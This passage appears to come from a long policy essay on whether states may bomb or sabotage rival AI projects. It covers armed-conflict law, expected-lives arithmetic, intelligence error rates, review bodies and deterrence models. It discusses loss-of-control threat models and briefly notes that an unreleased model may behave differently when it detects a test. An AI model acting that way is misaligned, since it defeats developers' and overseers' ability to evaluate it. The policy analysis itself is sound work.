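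Several other attacks took place in 2026, all during wars. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March were the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. In September Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere. An article from Georgia Tech also describes a missile strike on 11 March, apparently American or Israeli, on a data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran. It lists a reported second attack on Amazon in Bahrain on 1 April and an Iranian claim to have hit an Oracle site in Dubai the next day.

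### When the law permits an attack on a data centre

A preventive strike would have to comply with the law of armed conflict from the start. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that Iran started an armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain by bombarding them, and that the same rules bind aggressors and victims.

An attacker may lawfully target a building only if it is a military objective. This means that its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and that destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre meets this definition if it processes an army's intelligence or runs its planning software, but not if it trained a military model last year and has done nothing for the army since. The word "purpose" covers future use, but according to Just Security,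 that use must be almost certain. A speculative advantage does not count, and an attacker who is in doubt should treat the site as civilian.

A government that fears domination would struggle to meet this standard in month 8 unless the rival's leaders had already decided to use the system in an attack. A government that fears loss of control would have an even weaker legal case, because that danger has nothing to do with the rival's army, and so a purely commercial data centre remains a civilian object. The attacker could not justify bombing it by arguing that the attack would save more people than it killed, because in the law of armed conflict proportionality never makes a civilian object a lawful target.

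The treaty rule quoted in Just Security forbids attacks on civilian objects even in reprisal, so Ukraine's strikes on Yandex were lawful only if the sites were military objectives.

Many large data centres serve both armies and civilians. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) notes that the law has no category for such "dual-use" sites, only military objectives and civilian objects. If the army uses part of the building, the whole building can become a lawful target. The United States and Israel give no separate weight to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to those servers as civilian harm, and would expect the attacker to use a less destructive method if one would work, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone.

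On either view, the attacker has to count foreseeable deaths and injuries among people who lose medical care, but can ignore inconveniences such as a missing taxi. A glucose monitor that stops working counts if the wearer could come to harm, and a frozen bank account counts only if it leads to something like severe hunger. This seems too narrow as a moral test, because a business that loses six months' income has suffered a real loss even if nobody falls ill. These effects are also hard to predict, since companies seldom reveal which services run in which building.

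Commentators disagree about how strict the law is, or should be. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls Iran's strikes on the Amazon sites likely war crimes, while Just Security declines to judge them because no public evidence shows whether any army was using the sites. Just Security's position seems sounder given what is known. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, thinks data centres should never be lawful targets. That rule would protect people like Yandex's customers, but an army could then make its planning software safe from attack by moving it to a commercial cloud.

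An attacker must also judge each site separately. Ukraine has attacked the Russian online retailer Wildberries, and the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* warns that a campaign of 21 strikes makes it tempting to conclude that the whole company has become a target. An attacker would face the same temptation with an AI company that owned fifty data centres and trained its most dangerous model in three.

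### Sabotage that kills nobody

Suppose the neighbour could instead disable the project with a cyberattack that injured no one. Much of the case against preventive war would then no longer apply, leaving aside whether the AI itself could be wronged. McMahan's most serious objection was that such wars kill soldiers who have done little or nothing to become liable to attack. The cyberattack would kill no one, and it is quite plausible that a company that knowingly endangered everyone is liable to have its computers disabled.

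Mistaken sabotage would also be easier to put right than a mistaken bombing. If the intelligence turned out to be wrong, the attacker could apologise and pay for new equipment, but could not bring back anyone killed in a bombing. So it seems reasonable to require less evidence for sabotage than for bombing, but still a good deal, because the sabotaged company may have done nothing wrong.

Sovereignty remains a problem because a country has a right to regulate its own industry without foreign agencies breaking into its companies' computers. That right is weaker when the industry endangers people abroad, since no country is entitled to risk everyone else's lives. But many governments have capable hackers, and if each may sabotage any foreign project it considers too dangerous, Luban's worry about a general permission to strike first applies to sabotage too.

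The danger of escalation is smaller but remains. The victim may not know whether the sabotage is the whole attack or the start of a larger one. Copies of the model may also be stored on servers in neutral countries. UNIDIR warns that warring parties could feel compelled to attack data centres far from the fighting, which might widen a conflict.

Preventive action can cause deaths even when the method is nonviolent. A cyberattack that shuts down a cloud service for a week can harm a hospital's patients as much as bombing the data center behind the service. Stuxnet, which targeted Iran's centrifuges, also spread to unrelated computers in many countries. Secretly sabotaging a model may lead its owners to deploy a damaged and unpredictable system without knowing it, which would increase the risk of losing control of AI, even if the saboteur meant to reduce it.

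The law restrains cyberattacks less clearly than it restrains bombing. The rules on targeting cover cyber operations. But experts disagree about which operations count as "attacks", especially if they only manipulate data, according to *Military objectives* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. A government could exploit that uncertainty to interfere with civilian systems it could not lawfully bomb.

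If sabotage would work as well, bombing is unnecessary and therefore wrong. The case is harder if bombing would work better. Suppose sabotage would delay the project by three months and kill nobody, while bombing would delay it by ten months and kill 200 people. To justify the bombing, the generals would have to show that the extra seven months, not the full ten, were worth 200 lives and a greater risk of war.

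### Counting expected lives

The risk of a wider war can outweigh everything else. Suppose an attack has a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion people. Suppose the attack would also cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point if it stopped the rival's project for good, but by only 0.2 points if the rival rebuilt. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes a world population of 8 billion.

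| | The attack stops the project | The attack only delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of extinction | 1 percentage point | 0.2 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved | 80 million | 16 million |
| Expected deaths from nuclear war | 40 million | 40 million |
| Balance | 40 million saved | 24 million lost |

The rival's AI is equally dangerous in both columns, and war is equally likely. The verdict reverses only because the rival rebuilds in the right-hand column. With these figures, the attack has to cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point to save lives on balance. The United States and China could both rebuild fairly quickly, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to an attack by one on the other.

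Even the left-hand column doesn't establish that the attack would be proportionate, because most philosophers think it is worse to kill people than to fail to save them. If each expected death the attack causes counts twice as much as each one it prevents, the attack that stops the project does as much harm as good.

A defender of the attack could answer that nearly everyone who might die in the nuclear war would also die if humanity became extinct. The attack lowers the average person's risk of dying through extinction by one percentage point and adds a 0.5 per cent risk of dying in the war, so the average person should welcome it. This is a good reply, but the risks would not fall evenly. Suppose half of the 2 billion deaths would be among the roughly 1.75 billion people who live in the United States and China. The war would then add about 1.1 percentage points to the risk each of them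 faces, slightly more than the attack removes, but only about 0.3 points for everyone else. People in the two countries would be put at greater risk, without being asked, to make the rest of the world safer.

The table's figures are in millions, so the 200 people in the bombed building do not appear in it. Adding up expected lives is a useful check on whether an attack makes sense, but it leaves out everything McMahan and Tadros say about who is liable.

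### Supreme emergency

Some people will think survival matters so much that the usual limits no longer apply. Walzer accepts a version of this idea, which he calls "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. In a supreme emergency, a state may do things that are normally forbidden, including deliberately attacking civilians. The danger must be imminent and much worse than the occupation, reparations and lost territory of an ordinary defeat. The massacre or enslavement of a people would qualify.

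Walzer's main example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities. He thinks the bombing was defensible while Britain stood almost alone against the Nazis and had no other way of hurting Germany. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had joined the war and the danger of a Nazi victory had passed, that justification no longer held. But the bombing continued, and in February 1945 it killed about 25,000 people in Dresden, according to Lawfare.

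Extinction is grave enough for Walzer's supreme emergency exception, and so is the kind of domination that ends in massacre, but a rival's economic supremacy is not. Imminence is the greater obstacle, since a training run with months to go, whose owners have threatened nobody, fails almost every test of it. Walzer also relaxes the rules only for a country already fighting an aggressor, so the exception does not give anyone a right to start a war. Brian Orend, another just war theorist, thinks that even in a true supreme emergency, killing civilians would be wrong, though it could be excused.

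Without the requirement of imminence, an argument based only on the stakes permits far too much. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives, so a government that only counted lives could justify starting a war that killed 7,000 people to achieve it. If it also counted a trillion people who might live in the future, the same reduction would save a million expected lives. A government could claim a one-in-a-million effect for an attack on almost any powerful rival. Dick Cheney proposed treating a one per cent chance as a certainty, but with stakes this large, a government can reach much the same result by multiplying a tiny probability by the number of lives at stake.

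The rival could use the same reasoning. It might believe that its AI has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing some other catastrophe, and conclude that it may bomb anyone who interferes. Concern for future generations also gives reasons both for and against the attack. If the nuclear war in the table had a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction, the attack would raise the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, exactly as much as the delay would lower it.

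The size of a disaster still matters. A one-point cut in the risk of extinction is not tiny, and people rightly take costly precautions against much smaller risks. The sensible fix is to set aside probabilities that rest on no real evidence. A government could still act on a one-point cut if it had good grounds for believing in it. But it would need to distinguish that from a cut of a fifth of a point, because the larger cut would save 40 million expected lives and the smaller one would lose 24 million.

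## Who could judge the threat, and on what evidence?

A government needs to know a great deal about a rival's project to tell whether preventive action would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point or by a fifth of a point. From outside, it can learn a lot about the project's machines but much less about what they are producing.

### What outsiders can see

Hardware is the easiest thing to observe. Only a few factories make the best AI chips, so an intelligence service can trace many of the chips from maker to buyer. A large data centre needs a substation and cooling equipment, which show up in satellite photographs. Its electricity use gives a rough ceiling on the number of chips it can run. Scher and colleagues propose combining these methods with mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which a country can demand at a site it suspects.

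An analyst who knows how many chips a site has can work out the largest training run it could manage. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and companies typically get around 40 per cent of that speed in training. A site with 100,000 H100s could therefore perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. It would pass the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ operations, in about seven hours.

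But the same chips could be used for those 90 days to answer customers' questions or train dozens of small models. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continual physical access to the chips to tell how they were being used. They hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later reduce the need for visits.

Staff and publications give further clues. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, but a similar silence would be weaker evidence today because AI companies also keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. Anyone can test a published model, but this only shows what the company could do when it finished that model. Company statements are poor evidence because companies have reason to exaggerate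 their progress when raising money and to play it down when they fear regulation or sabotage.

Outsiders can't see a laboratory's algorithms, what its unreleased models can do, or what its owners intend. If the laboratory finds a training method that needs a tenth of the computing power, an analyst who counts only chips will underestimate the project by a factor of ten. Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on research and would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, since developing a new algorithm doesn't require a new building. Even the developers may misjudge an unreleased model if it behaves differently when it detects a test.

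Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He still wants the United States to gather as much of this intelligence as possible, and expects it to become more important than reporting on foreign armies. These views are consistent, because good intelligence can also show a frightened government that it has nothing to fear.

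### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose an intelligence agency examines 1,000 suspected AI projects, of which 5 per cent are on the verge of superintelligence. The agency flags 90 per cent of these, but it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. All these figures are invented.

| | On the verge | Not on the verge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
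| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged projects, or about 32 per cent, are on the verge. A government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong about two times in three, even with a method that sounds 90 per cent accurate. Harmless projects are so common that the tenth of them flagged by mistake outnumber the dangerous projects flagged correctly.

Catching more of the dangerous projects would barely raise the chance that a flagged project is dangerous. If the agency caught all 50, that chance would rise only to 34 per cent. If it instead cut its false alarm rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the chance would rise to 70 per cent. Agencies tend to get more blame for missed threats than for false alarms, so they may try to catch more threats when reducing false alarms would help more.

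A second opinion also helps if it is independent. If another agency, whose method was equally accurate and whose errors were independent of the first agency's, flagged the same project, the chance that the project was dangerous would rise to 81 per cent. But if both agencies relied on the same defector or the same satellite photograph, the second opinion would add almost nothing. Several agencies can then agree and all be wrong, as they were about Iraq in 2003.

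Nobody knows any of these percentages. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record from which to calculate how many suspected projects are close to building one, or how often analysts can tell. An agency could still measure part of its accuracy by having its analysts assess an American laboratory using only the evidence they would have about a Chinese one, then comparing their conclusions with what the laboratory's staff know. If the analysts did badly, the government would have little reason to trust their assessments of Chinese laboratories.

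### What probability would be enough?

One answer compares the harms. Let *p* be the chance that the project is dangerous, *B* the harm that a strike would avert if it is, and *D* the harm the strike would do. On average, the strike does more good than harm if *p* is greater than *D*/*B*. If *B* is ten times *D*, any probability above 10 per cent would be enough, and the flagged project would easily meet that threshold.

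With extinction at stake, though, this has the same problem as any argument from the stakes alone. Even if the strike were expected to cause 40 million deaths from nuclear war, any probability of extinction above half a per cent would be enough to justify it on this reasoning.

Courts use stricter standards because they decide whether to harm a particular person who may have done nothing wrong. In most civil cases in England and America, the claim has to be more likely true than not. For criminal cases, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, that ratio requires a probability of guilt of about 91 per cent. The evidence against the flagged project meets neither standard, and a second independent alarm would be enough only for the civil one.

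Missing even one project that would destroy humanity would be far worse than freeing ten murderers, which is a fair reason not to copy the criminal standard exactly. But the 32 per cent is only the chance that the project is close to superintelligence. If developers would lose control of three in ten such systems, the chance that the project will cause a disaster is just under 10 per cent. A government with this much evidence can also get more, for instance by demanding an inspection, and the response will change the odds.

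The standard of proof should depend on the measure. A 32 per cent chance is more than enough to justify demanding an inspection or restricting chip sales. For sabotage that injures nobody, the government should at least think it more likely than not that the project is dangerous, since otherwise most of the projects it sabotages will be harmless. For a bombing that would kill cleaners and technicians, it should meet something close to the criminal standard unless it has no time to learn more.

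### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN made the error public on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), which relied on four people familiar with the episode.

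Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. The military prepared to intercept the ship. According to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were in the air.

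Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of how the error was caught. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They then called off the operation. It is reassuring that someone checked, but the check came very late. CNN also found that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying what AI produces, as Schuler notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), so the next such report may not get the same scrutiny.

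An anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and a boarding might have ended with only an apology. Intelligence services made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 American officials were confident that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found no such chemicals. In 2026 AI made it quicker to produce a similar mistake, and the familiar format made the mistake harder to notice.

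Inspectors could settle the accusation against the *Yinhe* by opening its containers. A false report that a laboratory was weeks from superintelligence would be much harder to disprove, because the laboratory's own engineers might disagree about how close they were.

American oversight of military AI was thin when the incident happened. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten posts by February. After CNN's report, three senior Democratic senators asked the government to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran, according to *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026).

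Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary disasters to pay attention to this real one. But the two worries are closely connected, because a government frightened enough of rogue AI to bomb a data centre would depend on the same analysts, who might be using the same chatbots.

In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) takes seriously the idea that better AI could make decisions about war safer, because people's own record is so poor. Governments have regularly overestimated their chances in war, and in February 2022 many experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Software would not be influenced by a desire for revenge or the need to protect a career. Renic nevertheless thinks that AI forecasts would give leaders false confidence, since much of what decides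 a war, such as morale and luck, is impossible to measure. The objection is even stronger for forecasts about superintelligence, because a model can learn from thousands of past wars but has no past cases from which to estimate how likely a rival project is to escape control.

### Buchanan and Keohane's proposal

A frightened government is a poor judge of its own evidence. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), philosopher Allen Buchanan and political scientist Robert Keohane propose outside review. They think preventive force can be justified, but only within institutions that protect vulnerable countries from unjustified attacks and still allow action against real dangers.

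Under their scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force must first put its case to an international body. It must also agree to let impartial investigators judge the attack afterwards, and to accept penalties, such as paying compensation, if they find the attack unjustified. States that oppose an attack are also held accountable if they block action against a real danger.

The penalties would discourage attacks based on weak evidence. Suppose a state has to pay $20 billion if it destroys a harmless data centre. If it attacks on a 32 per cent chance that the project is dangerous, its expected penalty is $13.6 billion. If it waits until it is 95 per cent sure, the expected penalty is $1 billion. A government's willingness to accept these terms would also help other countries judge its confidence, since one that publicly claimed to be certain but refused to risk the money would probably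 be less certain than it claimed.

For AI, the hard part is judging an attack afterwards. Investigators can search a country for chemical weapons, but bombing a data centre may destroy the records they need, and the victim may deny them access to whatever survives. They could perhaps establish how large the training run was and whether its managers had ignored warnings, but not whether an unfinished system would have escaped control. They would therefore have to judge whether the attacker's evidence was good enough at the time. This is also a fairer test, because a government that acts carefully on excellent evidence may still be wrong, and a reckless one may be right by chance.

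A penalty also works only if someone can collect it. If a government destroys its rival's project so that it can finish its own superintelligence first, and succeeds, nobody will be able to make it pay. The state could be required to deposit the money abroad before it attacked, but a government that expected to dominate the world might willingly give up $20 billion.

The philosopher Steven Lee objected to the whole approach in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), disputing that preventive force can be justified at all. McMahan's account of liability suggests one reason to share Lee's doubts. A fair hearing can improve the evidence, but it doesn't change what the technicians in the data centre have done, so it doesn't make them any more liable to attack. Buchanan and Keohane can accept this and still say that review makes wrongful attacks rarer and gives a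 country a claim to compensation when an attack harms its innocent people.

### Two other reviewers

The Security Council can already review a preventive attack beforehand, but a government that presents bad evidence there faces no automatic penalty. A permanent member that vetoes a justified attack faces none either, whereas under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme it would at least have to answer for the veto.

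Under Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty, an Executive Council would review an attack only after it had happened. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI development could join later. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

The council would have a great advantage over the Security Council, because the treaty's inspections and chip records would often show what the target had been doing. But it would be an odd court, because its members could be parties to the cases they reviewed. If the United States and China together bombed a data centre in Brazil, they would review their own attack, and if one of them bombed the other, the attacker and the victim would conduct the review together.

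In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later suggested another way around the Security Council. A state would agree in advance to intervention on its own territory under conditions it had helped to set. The African Union's members did something similar in 2000, when they adopted a founding treaty that gave the Union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. If members of an AI treaty consented in this way, an attack on a member that violated the treaty would be much easier to justify, but their consent would not help justify an attack on a non-member.

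### Too slow, or captured?

The usual objection to review is that it would take too long. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council condemned the invasion the same day but took nearly four months to authorise force. In 2011 it authorised force in Libya about a month after the uprising began. The nine-month hypothetical includes three months of AI-driven research, which would be enough time for the council to decide at the pace it set over Libya, but not at the pace it set over Kuwait. If the window lasted only days, both would be too slow.

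Supporters of review can answer that most of the work could be done before any emergency. States could agree on what counts as evidence and keep inspectors at the largest sites, so that in month 8 the council would only have to decide whether a familiar project had crossed an agreed line. This answer is good for projects that inspectors already watch, but much weaker for a secret project, where a state might need an emergency exception that let it act first and face review afterwards. Every attacker would then claim an emergency, but states would have less reason to claim one falsely if the penalties were much heavier for those that skipped the hearing and proved wrong.

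Critics also worry that powerful states would control the body meant to restrain them. Adding members would make this less likely but would slow the body down. Defenders can reply that the United States and China would ignore a council in which they had no say. That is probably true, and it is a reason to give them seats, but it is a weaker reason to let them decide what the evidence shows.

States could have inspectors from many countries establish and publish the facts, and have a separate, smaller council decide whether to authorise force. The council might still decide badly, but it would have to do so in public and against the findings of inspectors who had visited the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency has shown that inspectors can contradict a powerful government even when they cannot stop it from going to war.

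This arrangement would probably protect middle-sized countries most, since the great powers might otherwise attack their projects on weak evidence. Nobody could enforce a penalty in a dispute between the United States and China, where the council would mainly give a worried government somewhere to demand an inspection before it resorted to force.

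## Does readiness to attack prevent war or provoke it?

Since nobody could enforce a ruling against the United States or China, peace between them would depend largely on what each expected the other to do. Advocates of MAIM think a standing threat of sabotage would discourage both from racing to superintelligence. Critics think it would make both race faster and attack sooner. A theory from political science about why states start preventive wars helps explain when each view is likely to be right.

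### Why a rising power struggles to reassure its rival

War is puzzling because it destroys things the two sides could have shared. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a country called Strongland that has an 80 per cent chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville, in a war. Both would do better to split whatever they are quarrelling over roughly 80 to 20 than to fight for it.

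In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why two sides might fight even when both would prefer some deal to war. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which one side will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody can stop it.

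Fearon thinks preventive wars come from a commitment problem. A rising power can promise to keep treating its neighbour well, but both sides know that once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more. The declining state may therefore attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

His main example is the First World War. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise that it wouldn't, but the promise would have been worthless because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia's army had grown.

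Fearon's declining state would have a reason to attack even if it understood its rival's intentions perfectly and knew they would never change. Patell and Guest, by contrast, worry that a country's intentions may change as it becomes more powerful.

### A worked example

In a simple version of Fearon's model, two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each period, such as a year. The declining state has a chance *p* of winning a war now, and the winner keeps the prize for good. War lowers the declining state's payoff by *c* per period. Each period matters *d* times as much as the one before it, so if *d* is 0.9, next year counts nine-tenths as much as this year. Once the rival has grown stronger, it can credibly leave the declining state at most *v* per period.

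Fighting now is worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for is the whole prize this period and *v* in every period after that, so it gains by attacking when

(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *dv*/(1 − *d*).

With *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.3, peace is worth at most 3.7 to the state. It attacks if *c* is 0.1, because fighting is then worth 5, but not if *c* is 0.3, because fighting is then worth 3.

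A small risk of nuclear war could explain that difference in cost. Suppose a conventional war costs 0.1 per period and a nuclear war would cost another 4, four times the value of the prize. A one-in-twenty chance of nuclear war then adds 0.2 to the expected cost, raising *c* to 0.3. The declining state would probably still win the war, but it is better off accepting a poor deal.

Fear of domination affects the other side of the comparison by lowering the value of peace. The table shows how much nuclear risk a government would accept to attack, depending on what it expects to happen if it waits.

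| What the government expects if it waits | Most that peace is worth | It attacks if the chance of nuclear war is below |
|---|---|---|
| A poor deal (*v* = 0.3) | 3.7 | 3.25 per cent |
| Total domination, leaving it nothing (*v* = 0) | 1 | 10 per cent |
| Its own destruction (*v* = −1) | −8 | 32.5 per cent |

The one-in-twenty risk would stop the first government but not the other two. Nuclear weapons can therefore prevent war during ordinary shifts in power and still fail to deter a government that expects to lose everything. Rendall and colleagues think the United States or China might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The government would also act on its own estimate of the risk, and Katzke and Futerman point out that it might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war.

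The example makes nuclear deterrence look somewhat stronger than it does in Fearon's own model, because it keeps *v* fixed. In his model, the rising state leaves the declining state just enough to stop it from fighting later. When war becomes more costly, the declining state's threat to fight later weakens, and the rising state can leave it less. If the declining state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a later war, *v* is 0.4 − *c*. Raising *c* from 0.1 to 0.3 then cuts *v* from 0.3 to 0.1. Peace is then worth only 1.9 to the declining state, so it still attacks. Stopping it would take a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war on these assumptions.

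### Would the loser really be left with nothing?

Fearon doubts that AI could reduce a nuclear-armed country to that position. In a chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States. The United States has vastly larger forces but has not been able to overthrow the Kim regime or make it give up its weapons. A country with AGI would face the same difficulty unless it could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

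Either would be extremely hard. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb, in an operation with thousands of steps that it could never fully test. If it built a superb missile defence instead, its rival could hide bombs inside the attacker's territory in advance. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and it nearly always cares more about its own survival than the stronger side does. If he is right, *v* would stay well above zero even for a country that had lost the AI race badly.

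He also objects to assuming that AGI could have any power the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy AGI projects everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power. This is a good argument against bombing a rival's project and then finishing your own, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt and would use force to maintain it.

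Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair reason not to be certain, but being unable to imagine how something would happen is also weak evidence on which to start a war. Still, whether a government attacks will depend on what its leaders believe, and Rendall and colleagues add that even groundless fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

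### What the RAND study found

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of RAND's study of the subject, asked what could push a government into such a war. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the study's four variables:

- what sort of shift in the balance of power the government expects
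- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- how much each kind would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, including a peace in which the rival makes excessive demands

The first and last variables affect what peace is worth, and the middle two affect what an attack is worth, so they fit Fearon's model closely. Burdette and Demelash apply the variables to three scenarios in which the pressure might lead to war. They find that war is unlikely, but that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one.

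Under the model, a monopolist might be more dangerous than a country that is behind. The country that is behind would be attacking a stronger rival over a technology that nobody has built yet, while a country that already has AGI knows what it can do and may have better weapons because of it. If the monopolist's chance of winning were 0.8 instead of 0.6, fighting would be worth 5 even at the higher cost of 0.3, and it would attack to avoid a *v* of 0.3. But a monopolist may also have less to fear. If losing its monopoly only meant sharing the prize equally, *v* would be 0.5, peace would be worth as much as 5.5, and it would have no reason to attack. The danger is greatest if the monopolist expects its rival to overtake it, or cannot tolerate the rival having AGI at all.

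According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to panic.

Clark warns that teaching politicians how powerful AI might become could also make them readier to attack. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that politicians who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against losing control of AI. Keeping leaders ignorant would therefore reduce one danger but increase the other, and it is probably too late to do so, since newspapers are already discussing bombing Chinese data centres.

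### Would the threat of sabotage slow the race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes MAIM as a way to deter such a race. But even if sabotage were effective enough to fear, a threatened state might change how it races instead of stopping.

A project that anyone can see might face a 5 per cent risk of serious sabotage each month. If it takes a year, it has a 54 per cent chance of finishing without serious sabotage. Dropping six months of safety testing would raise that chance to 74 per cent. Keeping the testing but hiding the project well enough to cut the monthly risk to 2 per cent would raise it to 78 per cent. A state determined to go ahead would therefore gain by hurrying, hiding or both, and each makes an accident harder for outsiders to prevent.

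Mazarr adds that a state may be able to block an attack if it reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike. That would give the state another reason to hurry and its rivals a reason to strike early. He and two RAND colleagues predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would search the other's laboratories for signs of danger and often misread them.

Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean, could not see the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. A government can't do much about the first condition and would hardly want the third, which leaves secrecy, and secrecy would probably fail. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide so large a project, and Delaney expects American AI projects to be too insecure to keep China from following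 their technical progress. A failed attempt would be worse than none, because the rival would learn of both the project and the effort to hide it.

Fearon also explains why fear of a surprise attack can itself be dangerous. He describes two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In his model, no peace is stable if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. If each side would win 70 per cent of the wars it started but only 30 per cent of those its rival started, the advantage would be 0.4. War costs of 0.1 each would be too low to keep the peace, but 0.25 each would be enough.

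Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused wars by itself, even in 1914. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer deals are good enough to stop both sides from attacking. A few large, exposed data centres could have this effect if each government thought it could cripple the other's AI by striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that the worst threats would apply only to fully automated research. In the example of the year-long project, a project that stayed within the limits would then face zero monthly risk, so hurrying would no longer help it.

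That answer works only if the developer believes that obeying the limits will keep it safe, so the saboteur has a commitment problem too. A country with secret access to its rival's data centres will be tempted to sabotage even a project that stays within the limits, because every delay helps the country's own companies. It would have to convince the rival that it would resist this temptation, perhaps for years.

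No one has tried MAIM, so the evidence comes mostly from nuclear programmes. Iraq pursued its programme in secret after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, and Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed sites. Both were responding to attacks rather than threats, so the evidence is imperfect, but it suggests that frightened governments hide what they are doing. A general readiness to sabotage any project that looks dangerous seems more likely to make rivals race faster and in secret than to stop them. A threat to enforce a limit that both sides have accepted has a better chance of stopping them, because each side knows what it must do to avoid sabotage.

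### Would either side stop if the other did?

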